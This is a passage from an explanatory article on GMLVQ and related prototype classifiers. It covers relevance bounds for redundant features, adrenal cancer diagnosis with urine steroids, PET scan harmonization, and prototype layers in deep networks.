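ω′ = ω − Σ (ω · v) v

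where the sum runs over all perpendicular unit directions v without variation. Of all the equivalent weight vectors, this one has the smallest sum of squares, so it is unique.

For the duplicated measurement, the direction without variation is (1, −1), scaled to length 1. Removing it turns every row of the table into (0.5, 0.5) and the canceling noise weights of 5 and −5 into zeros.

This makes the profile unique but can hide useful features. In *Inferring Feature Relevances from Metric Learning* (2015), Schulz, Mokbel and colleagues, including Biehl and Hammer, pointed out that correlated features now share their relevance. Ten copies of a measurement would each get a weight of 0.1, and so a diagonal relevance of 0.01, whereas a single copy would have a relevance of 1.

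### Relevance bounds

Schulz and colleagues concluded that relevance profiles are largely random when features are very numerous or highly correlated. They computed how small and how large each weight could be instead of settling on one profile. Frénay and colleagues had introduced such relevance bounds for linear mappings, and Schulz and colleagues extended them to learned metrics.

The bounds reflect an older distinction in feature selection. A feature is strongly relevant if the output depends on it even when all the other features are known. It is weakly relevant if it carries useful information that other features can replace.

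For each row ω of Ω, the method finds the smallest possible sum of absolute weights, μ, among all the equivalent weight vectors. It then finds each feature's smallest and largest absolute weight among the vectors that reach this minimum. For the duplicated measurement, μ is 1. The weights (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) all qualify, but (3, −2) does not, because its absolute values add up to 5. Each copy therefore has bounds of 0 and 1, which means it is replaceable but may be as important as any other feature. A useful feature with no substitute has a lower bound above zero, and the two canceling noise features have bounds of 0 and 0.

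Finding these bounds is a linear programming problem, which standard software solves efficiently. Each feature requires solving three of these problems per row, one for the lower bound and two for the upper, because the largest absolute weight may be positive or negative. Real features are rarely exact copies, so Schulz and colleagues also ignored directions with very little variation and allowed the sum of weights to exceed μ by 1%.

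The bounds do not exactly match the definitions of strong and weak relevance. If one feature carries the same information as two others together, the method favors the single feature because using it requires less total weight, although all three are replaceable.

Schulz and colleagues first tested the bounds on an artificial XOR problem, in which the class depends on the combination of two values. Features 1 to 3 were noisy copies of one value, feature 4 was the other, and features 5 and 6 were irrelevant. GMLVQ made no errors, but its main direction gave features 1 and 3 about half the weight of feature 4 and made feature 2 look useless. The bounds recovered the true structure. They showed that feature 4 was irreplaceable and that each of features 1 to 3 was replaceable but could carry as much weight as feature 4. The bounds for features 5 and 6 were close to zero. Lasso, which favors few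 non-zero weights, ranked the three copies in an arbitrary order. Ridge regression, which favors small weights, treated them equally but did not show that any one of them could be dropped.

Schulz and colleagues sorted the wine spectra into three classes by alcohol content and made the task harder by training on the smaller part of the data and testing on the larger. Every lower bound was zero, so no single channel was indispensable, and most upper bounds were low. Replacing the original weights with the bounded ones cut the average test error from 0.29 to 0.14, while the training error stayed the same. The original weights probably did worse on the test data because new spectra vary in directions where the training spectra did not, so the arbitrary weights there start to affect decisions. The 0.14 is somewhat optimistic because Schulz and colleagues used the test error to choose how many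 directions to keep.

### Shorter profiles

Brinkrolf and Hammer used the same freedom to shorten profiles. A feature influences the metric unless its entire column in Ω is zero, so their penalty pushes whole columns towards zero. They then search, one feature at a time, for a small set of features that reproduces the trained mapping as closely as possible.

On artificial data with many redundant and irrelevant features, this method kept 99.9% accuracy after three quarters of the features were removed. Ordinary LGMLVQ fell to 84% when features were removed according to their relevance weights. This is further evidence that raw weights are a poor guide to which features matter when features are redundant.

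Brinkrolf and Hammer's results only partly support their conclusion that users can remove more than 90% of the features without loss. On smartphone data with 561 features, accuracy fell from 97.8% with half the features removed to 93.8% with 90% removed. On images of handwritten digits with 5,000 features, accuracy stayed at 95.3% with 98% removed, but ordinary LGMLVQ did slightly better at every level of removal. A short profile is easier to read, but it can leave out features that would have worked just as well.

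### When good models disagree

Relevance bounds describe the possible weights for one trained mapping, and a different mapping with a similar error can have different bounds. Schulz and colleagues found an example among 147 patients with benign or malignant adrenal tumors, described by 32 steroid markers. They compared GMLVQ with large margin nearest neighbor, which learns the same kind of matrix but compares each case with stored cases instead of prototypes. The test errors were 0.03 and 0.05, a difference of about one patient out of 37. Both metrics gave large weights to a few of the same markers, such as number 19, but often to different ones.

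Göpfert, Pfannschmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretation of Linear Classifiers by Means of Feature Relevance Bounds*, therefore study all linear classifiers of similar quality instead of a single mapping. They train a support vector machine as a baseline, then find the smallest and largest weight each feature takes among linear classifiers that fit the data about as well and have a similar total weight. A feature is strongly relevant if all of these classifiers use it, and weakly relevant if only some do.

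Göpfert and colleagues applied this to a public breast cancer benchmark with 30 features, the mean, standard error and worst value of ten properties of cell nuclei. All 30 features were weakly relevant. To check this, they left out each feature in turn, and performance never got worse. But when they kept only the ten standard errors, the standard error of the nuclear area became indispensable. A feature's relevance therefore depends on which other features are in the data set.

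Biehl and Sofie Lövdal, in Groningen, looked for alternative models more directly. *Iterated Relevance Matrix Analysis (IRMA) for the identification of class-discriminative subspaces* (2024) describes a method that trains GMLVQ, takes the direction with the most weight, and trains again with that direction blocked. The rounds continue, each blocking all the directions found so far, until accuracy is close to chance.

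On the same breast cancer data, the mean nuclear area and its standard error looked irrelevant in the first model but were the most important features in the second, and the two models had virtually the same accuracy. Someone who had trained only the first model would have dismissed both features. A different feature was the most important in the third model, and accuracy did not fall to about 0.84 until the fifth.

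Five features had relevances below 0.02 in all of the first four models, and Lövdal and Biehl suggest that these could be considered irrelevant. Göpfert and colleagues, however, had found that each of the 30 features could be used by some good linear classifier. Lövdal and Biehl acknowledge that such results depend strongly on the method. They also do not yet have a way to combine the models' relevance profiles into one, because the models are not equally accurate.

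### Explanations from distances

Equivalent weights give the same distances for the cases used in training, so an explanation based on distances is less exposed to the problem. One use is to explain why a classifier has declined to classify a case. A common measure of certainty for prototype models is

r = (d⁻ − d⁺) / (d⁻ + d⁺)

where d⁺ is the distance to the nearest prototype and d⁻ is the distance to the nearest prototype of another class. The classifier rejects a case if r falls below a threshold. Distances of 4 and 6 give r = 0.2, while 104 and 106 give less than 0.01. The measure therefore rejects cases far from every prototype as well as cases on the border between classes, but the number does not show which kind a rejected case is.

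*Causes of Rejects in Prototype-based Classification* (Brinkrolf, Vaquet and colleagues, 2024) divides the cases a classifier rejects into borderline cases and outliers. For two prototypes, it defines the region between the classes as a double cone with a prototype at each tip. A rejected case is borderline if it lies inside the double cone and an outlier if it lies outside. A doctor might treat a borderline case as an uncertain diagnosis and repeat the measurements for an outlier.

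They tested this on the adrenal data by altering cases that the classifier had accepted. Blending the data of patients from opposite classes produced borderline cases 76% to 82% of the time and almost no outliers. Adding strong noise to five markers produced outliers 61% of the time and borderline cases 7% of the time. The method so far handles only two classes.

### Relevance to the classifier and relevance in the world

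Even a unique weight describes only how the classifier uses a feature. In the earlier blood-test example, the relevance matrix gives substances A and B a weight of 0.5 each. Neither can replace the other, so these weights are not arbitrary, and the classifier needs B. But the disease does not affect B. The classifier uses B only to help cancel out the normal variation that B shares with A.

Statisticians call B a suppressor variable. According to *Scrutinizing XAI Using Linear Ground-Truth Data with Suppressor Variables*, some methods for explaining machine learning models highlight such variables even though these have no statistical association with the outcome. Haufe and colleagues (2013) described the same problem in brain recordings, where a classifier's weights can mislead researchers about where or when a signal arises.

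A feature can also be informative about the label but go unused by the most accurate classifier. If a disease is so rare that the most accurate rule is to call everyone healthy, that rule uses no features, even if some of them raise the risk considerably. For this reason, Göpfert and colleagues distinguish a feature's relevance to the label from its relevance to a particular classifier.

Neither kind of relevance shows that a feature is a cause. In *FRI*, Pfannschmidt, Göpfert and colleagues (2019) released a Python library that computes the bounds for linear models. They note that feature selection can pick up spurious effects and correlations instead of causes, and they present the library as a base for further experiments. The library lists every feature that could matter, including those that a single profile would hide, and experiments then have to show which are causes.

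## Where have these classifiers been used, and are they accepted as alternatives to deep networks?

The best-documented use of matrix learning is in diagnosing tumors of the adrenal glands, which produce steroid hormones. About 5% of CT and MRI examinations reveal an adrenal mass by chance. Most are harmless adenomas, but a few are adrenocortical carcinomas, which surgery can cure only if they are found early. Imaging distinguishes the two poorly, so many patients have an adrenal gland removed because of a mass that proves benign.

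### A urine test for adrenal cancer

Clinicians led the search for a better test, with Biehl as their machine learning partner. In *Urine steroid metabolomics as a biomarker tool for detecting malignancy* (2011), the team measured 32 steroids in 24-hour urine samples from 102 patients with adenomas and 45 with carcinomas, and trained GMLVQ to tell the two groups apart. It correctly identified 90% of the carcinomas (sensitivity) and 90% of the adenomas (specificity). The team then used GMLVQ to select the nine most useful steroids, which alone gave 88% for both measures. Another set might have worked as well, because steroids are correlated, but a laboratory test needs only one effective set. The steroid pattern also made biological sense, because the carcinomas produced mostly steroids from the early stages of synthesis.

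Nearly a third of these patients had cancer, a far higher proportion than among people whose adrenal mass is found by chance. Bancos, Taylor and colleagues (2020) therefore tested the method on newly diagnosed patients in the EURINE-ACT study, reported in *Urine steroid metabolomics for the differential diagnosis of adrenal incidentalomas*. Biehl was one of more than 50 authors, and their affiliations included only one computer science institute, Biehl's.

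They trained GMLVQ on 15 steroids from 139 earlier patients. They then scored each new patient by the distances to the carcinoma and adenoma prototypes, and used two thresholds to divide the scores into low, moderate and high risk. The hospitals did not see these results, so the test could not influence treatment. The researchers also dropped seven centers that had preferentially recruited patients with large, suspicious masses. That left 2,017 patients in 11 countries, 98 of them with adrenocortical carcinoma.

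| Result | Patients with this result | Of these, with the cancer | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor of 4 cm or more | 488 | 96 | 19.7% |
| Suspicious imaging | 493 | 97 | 19.7% |
| High-risk steroid result | 240 | 83 | 34.6% |
| Large tumor and suspicious imaging | 247 | 95 | 38.5% |
| All three | 106 | 81 | 76.4% |

The positive predictive value is the share of patients with a given result who have the cancer. Every patient gets a scan anyway, so the difference between the last two rows is the fairest measure of what the steroid test adds. Adding the test cut the number of benign tumors in the suspicious group from 107 to 19. It also removed 14 of the 95 adrenocortical carcinomas from that group, although 12 of those were still classed as moderate risk.

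The test does not detect other cancers well. Only seven of the 65 patients with other malignant tumors had a high-risk steroid result, so a reassuring result for a large, suspicious mass doesn't rule out these other cancers.

### Why a good classifier gave many false alarms

Bancos and colleagues had set the thresholds so that a high-risk result would mean a probability of cancer above 65%, but the actual figure was 34.6%. The rarity of the disease is enough to explain the gap. A high-risk result was 10.4 times as common in patients with the cancer as in those without it. In the study, 98 patients had the cancer and 1,919 did not, so the odds before the test were about 1 to 20. Multiplying those odds by 10.4 gives about 0.53 to 1, a probability of 35%. The same calculation gives 81% for the 139 training patients, 40 of whom had the cancer.

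The classifier performed almost as well on new patients. Its area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the cancer scores higher than one without it, was 0.97 in 2011 and 0.946 in EURINE-ACT.

In an editorial published with the study, Adina Turcu of the University of Michigan and Axel Walch of the Helmholtz Zentrum München welcomed the test but called its specificity weak, according to MDedge's *Urine screen as part of triple test improves ID of adrenal cancer*. They would limit it to patients whose tumors are larger than 4 cm and look suspicious on imaging, about 12% of the total. Their objection is strongest if moderate results count as positive, because only 57.7% of patients without the cancer scored low risk. If only high-risk results count, specificity is about 92%, but the test misses 15 of the 98 cancers. The table supports the narrower use,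 since the test is most informative once size and imaging have raised suspicion.

EURINE-ACT compared a urine test with imaging, but did not compare GMLVQ with other classifiers on the same steroid data. It shows that GMLVQ works in this setting, but not that it is necessary.

### Cortisol, brain scans and dementia

A later study of benign tumors used the same patients. Some of these tumors release slightly too much cortisol without causing obvious symptoms, a condition linked to high blood pressure and diabetes. Prete, Abdi and colleagues (2026), in *Endocrine and metabolic determinants of cardiometabolic risk in mild autonomous cortisol secretion*, analyzed urine from 1,305 patients and used GMLVQ to separate those with this condition from those whose tumors released no excess hormones. The area under the curve was only 0.75, which is too low for a diagnostic test.

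The researchers were more interested in the model's prototypes and the relevance it gave each steroid. The prototype for mild cortisol excess had more cortisol-type products and fewer androgen products than the other prototype. The most relevant steroids were cortisol, androsterone and 11β-hydroxyandrosterone. Unlike the classic androgens, 11β-hydroxyandrosterone did not fall as cortisol rose, and it was higher in patients with high blood pressure or diabetes. One enzyme helps make both cortisol and the precursors of 11β-hydroxyandrosterone, and Prete and colleagues suggest it as a possible drug target, though they call the link to disease speculative.

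They also warn that a steroid can have a high relevance weight because it varies with other steroids, even when its average hardly differs between groups. They ran ordinary regressions on each steroid alongside GMLVQ. For a separate analysis of blood samples, they kept only substances that ranked in the top 500 in repeated runs of two methods.

In brain imaging, researchers have used the relevance matrix to find information that a classifier should ignore. FDG PET scans show how much sugar each part of the brain uses, but the images also depend on the scanner and its settings. If the Alzheimer's patients come from one hospital and the Parkinson's patients from another, a classifier can score well by recognizing the hospital. In *IRMA*, Lövdal, van Veen and colleagues (2025) addressed this with iterated relevance matrix analysis, the repeated training that Lövdal and Biehl had applied to the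 breast cancer data. They trained GMLVQ to identify which of four centers a healthy person's scan came from. Scans of healthy people of similar age and sex should look alike at every center, so the researchers treated every direction that separated the centers as a technical artifact and removed it. GMLVQ identified the centers almost perfectly in the first round, and after six rounds it found no remaining differences between them.

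They then trained a GMLVQ model to distinguish Parkinson's disease, Alzheimer's disease and dementia with Lewy bodies. Without the correction, its cross-validated accuracy was falsely high. That accuracy was still high after the correction, and the model did significantly better on patients it had not seen. The method requires scans of healthy people from every center, which many hospitals may not have.

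Lövdal, Meles and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of genetic factors on [18F]FDG PET metabolic phenotypes*, used this correction to apply a model trained in Groningen to 43 patients in Tel Aviv with dementia with Lewy bodies. The model classified 60% of them correctly and labeled 28% as having Alzheimer's. The distances to the prototypes were more informative than the labels. Patients with a mutation in the gene *GBA1*, which also raises the risk of Parkinson's, were closer to the Parkinson's prototype than those without it, who varied more and tended more towards Alzheimer's. These differences need confirmation in a larger group because the study included only 14 carriers and did not correct for testing several distances.

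### The case for small models

The medical studies use LVQ because researchers want to inspect the model. Villmann, Bohnsack and Kaden (2017), in *Can Learning Vector Quantization Be an Alternative to SVM and Deep Learning?*, made a broader case that also considers memory and computing time. Both are known before training starts because the user fixes the number of prototypes. With 15 features, two classes and one prototype per class, a GMLVQ model consists of 30 prototype values and 225 matrix entries. A support vector machine may need to keep many training cases, and a deep network may contain large pre-trained parts. Villmann and colleagues had driver-assistance systems and smart sensors in mind, where memory is limited and answers have to come fast.

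They also argued that the GLVQ cost function is easy to adapt. In EURINE-ACT, a classifier that called every patient free of adrenocortical carcinoma would have been right 95% of the time but missed every carcinoma. Instead of accuracy, versions of GLVQ can optimize a combination of precision and sensitivity, or the area under the curve. Others penalize declining to classify a case.

The review acknowledged that deep networks and support vector machines often match or exceed LVQ's accuracy, and recommended LVQ where slightly lower accuracy is acceptable. It included no benchmark of its own, so it did not show how much accuracy would be lost.

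### Accuracy against other methods

In 2020, Göpfert and colleagues in Hammer's group published one of the few direct comparisons. They tested LGMLVQ against three methods that compare a case with stored cases instead of prototypes: plain nearest neighbors, large margin nearest neighbor, and their own new method, which learns separate feature weights for every stored case.

| Data | Plain nearest neighbors | Large margin nearest neighbor | Weights for every case | LGMLVQ |
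|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adrenal tumors | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Breast cancer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Image segmentation | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Outdoor objects | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

The adrenal result is poor, since calling every tumor benign would already give an accuracy of 0.69. But Schulz and colleagues had reported test errors of 0.05 or less on the same 147 patients from 2011 for both GMLVQ and large margin nearest neighbor, and large margin nearest neighbor has an error of 0.19 here. Something in the setup, perhaps the scaling of the steroid values, probably made the task harder for every method. LGMLVQ may have been affected most because it has to fit a 32 × 32 matrix for each prototype to very few patients. Göpfert and colleagues do not give LGMLVQ's settings, and people who introduce a new method usually tune it more carefully than its rivals.

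On the other three data sets, LGMLVQ was within four points of the best method. The new method's advantage also requires storing every training case with its own weights, so the method lacks the small, fixed size that Villmann and colleagues valued.

The comparison suggests that LVQ is usually competitive with similar methods on tables of measurements and sometimes clearly worse. The comparison can't show whether LVQ is an alternative to deep learning, because none of these methods is a deep network.

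### Why images need a network first

The two approaches differ most on raw images and text. Shifting a photograph of a cat one pixel to the left changes thousands of pixel values, though it still shows the same cat. A photograph of a different object with similar colors in similar places may be closer to the original than the shifted copy is. A relevance matrix doesn't solve this, because it can only weight and add up pixel values, and the pixels that make up the cat differ from picture to picture. A full matrix would also need more than nine million entries for a color image of 32 × 32 pixels.

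One way around this is to change what the classifier compares. Mohammadi, Babai and Wilkinson (2024), in *Generalized Relevance Learning Grassmann Quantization*, extended GRLVQ to sets of images, such as many photographs of one face under different lighting. They represent each set, and each prototype, by the main directions in which its images vary. Relevance factors weight these directions instead of single pixels. They report better results than earlier image-set methods on digits, faces, objects and activities. *A prototype-based model for set classification* (2024) describes a similar approach for both images and text. Its model also shows how much each image or word vector contributed to a decision. Both methods need several vectors per case, so they do not help with a single photograph stored as one list of pixels.

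The more common solution is to let a deep network turn each image into a short list of learned features and to place the prototypes in that feature space. Villmann moved in this direction soon after the 2017 review, with three co-authors who worked at the carmaker Porsche. Their paper, *Prototype-based Neural Network Layers* (Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues, 2018), called the accuracy of neural networks on tasks such as image classification "unrivaled at the moment" and proposed building prototypes into these networks.

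### Prototypes inside deep networks

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, measured how much accuracy a network loses with a prototype layer. Working at Bielefeld, Hammer's university, they trained small image networks, froze them and compared three ways of making the final decision from the same learned features.

| Final step | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Larger photographs (Imagenette) |
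|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 98.24% | 78.97% | 73.20% |
| Support vector machine | 98.34% | 78.79% | 78.14% |
| GLVQ, one prototype per class | 97.82% | 79.18% | 76.40% |

GLVQ did about as well as the others, so prototypes need not reduce accuracy once a network has supplied good features. But GLVQ still depends on the network for those features, which makes it an alternative to the network's last layer and not to deep learning. The networks were small, and Khan and colleagues did not aim for the best accuracy. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, again with Villmann, report state-of-the-art accuracy for a deep prototype network on several benchmarks in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (2025).

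The harder problem is interpreting the result. A doctor can check the steroid levels in an adrenal prototype against experience, but a prototype in a network's feature space may be a list of 64 numbers that don't correspond to any named measurement. Relevance weights on those numbers are equally hard to interpret.

Khan and colleagues address this by storing each prototype as an image. It starts as a training picture, training adjusts its pixels, and the network converts it into features whenever the classifier computes a distance. Veen, Hadjichristodoulou and Biehl (2024), in *Interpreting Hybrid AI through Autodecoded Latent Space Entities*, instead combined GMLVQ with a decoder trained to turn points in feature space back into pictures. In both cases a user can see the prototype but not why the network places a given image close to it, because the network remains a black box.

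Prototypes guarantee that a small enough change to the input won't change the classification. Suppose a case is at distance 3 from the nearest correct prototype and 5 from the nearest wrong one. Moving the case by less than 1 changes each distance by less than 1, so the correct prototype stays closer. The safe radius is half the difference between the two distances. If the prototypes are in a deep network's feature space, this guarantee doesn't carry over to the image, because the network can turn a tiny change in the image into a large move in feature space. But if the network never stretches distances by more than a factor L, the safe radius in the image is the radius in feature space divided by L.

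Khan and colleagues trained their networks to limit this stretching by adding random noise to each image and penalizing large moves. They then attacked the digit classifiers with deliberately chosen changes of up to 20% of the brightness range. GLVQ with the new training got about 53% right, while every model without it fell to almost zero. But the training only encourages the limit, and on the small photographs 95% of sampled pairs exceeded it, so the formula gives no guarantee there. On the larger photographs, the training also lowered GLVQ's ordinary accuracy from 76.4% to 67.2%.

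### Interest outside the founding group

Most of the applied work still has close ties to the people who developed the methods. Biehl co-wrote the adrenal, cortisol and brain-scan harmonization studies. None of the founders co-wrote the dementia study, but several of its authors work at Groningen, Biehl's university. Clinicians elsewhere have accepted GMLVQ as part of a diagnostic tool, but that does not mean they chose it over other classifiers.

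Work on robustness shows more independent interest. Khan and colleagues describe how Václav Voráček and Matthias Hein, at the University of Tübingen, developed a nearest-prototype classifier in 2022 with tighter guarantees than GLVQ's. Voráček and Hein used GLVQ as a benchmark, and at one standard attack size on the digit images, their classifier was provably correct on about 6 percentage points more of the cases.

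Other deep networks also use prototypes. Khan and colleagues list several, including two that Cynthia Rudin, a prominent advocate of interpretable models, developed with co-workers. One decodes its prototypes back into images. The other, ProtoPNet, compares parts of a picture with typical parts from the training images. Like LVQ, these networks classify by similarity to stored examples, but they don't depend on relevance learning. A deep network that learns its features together with the prototypes can already perform the linear transformation that GMLVQ's matrix Ω would add.
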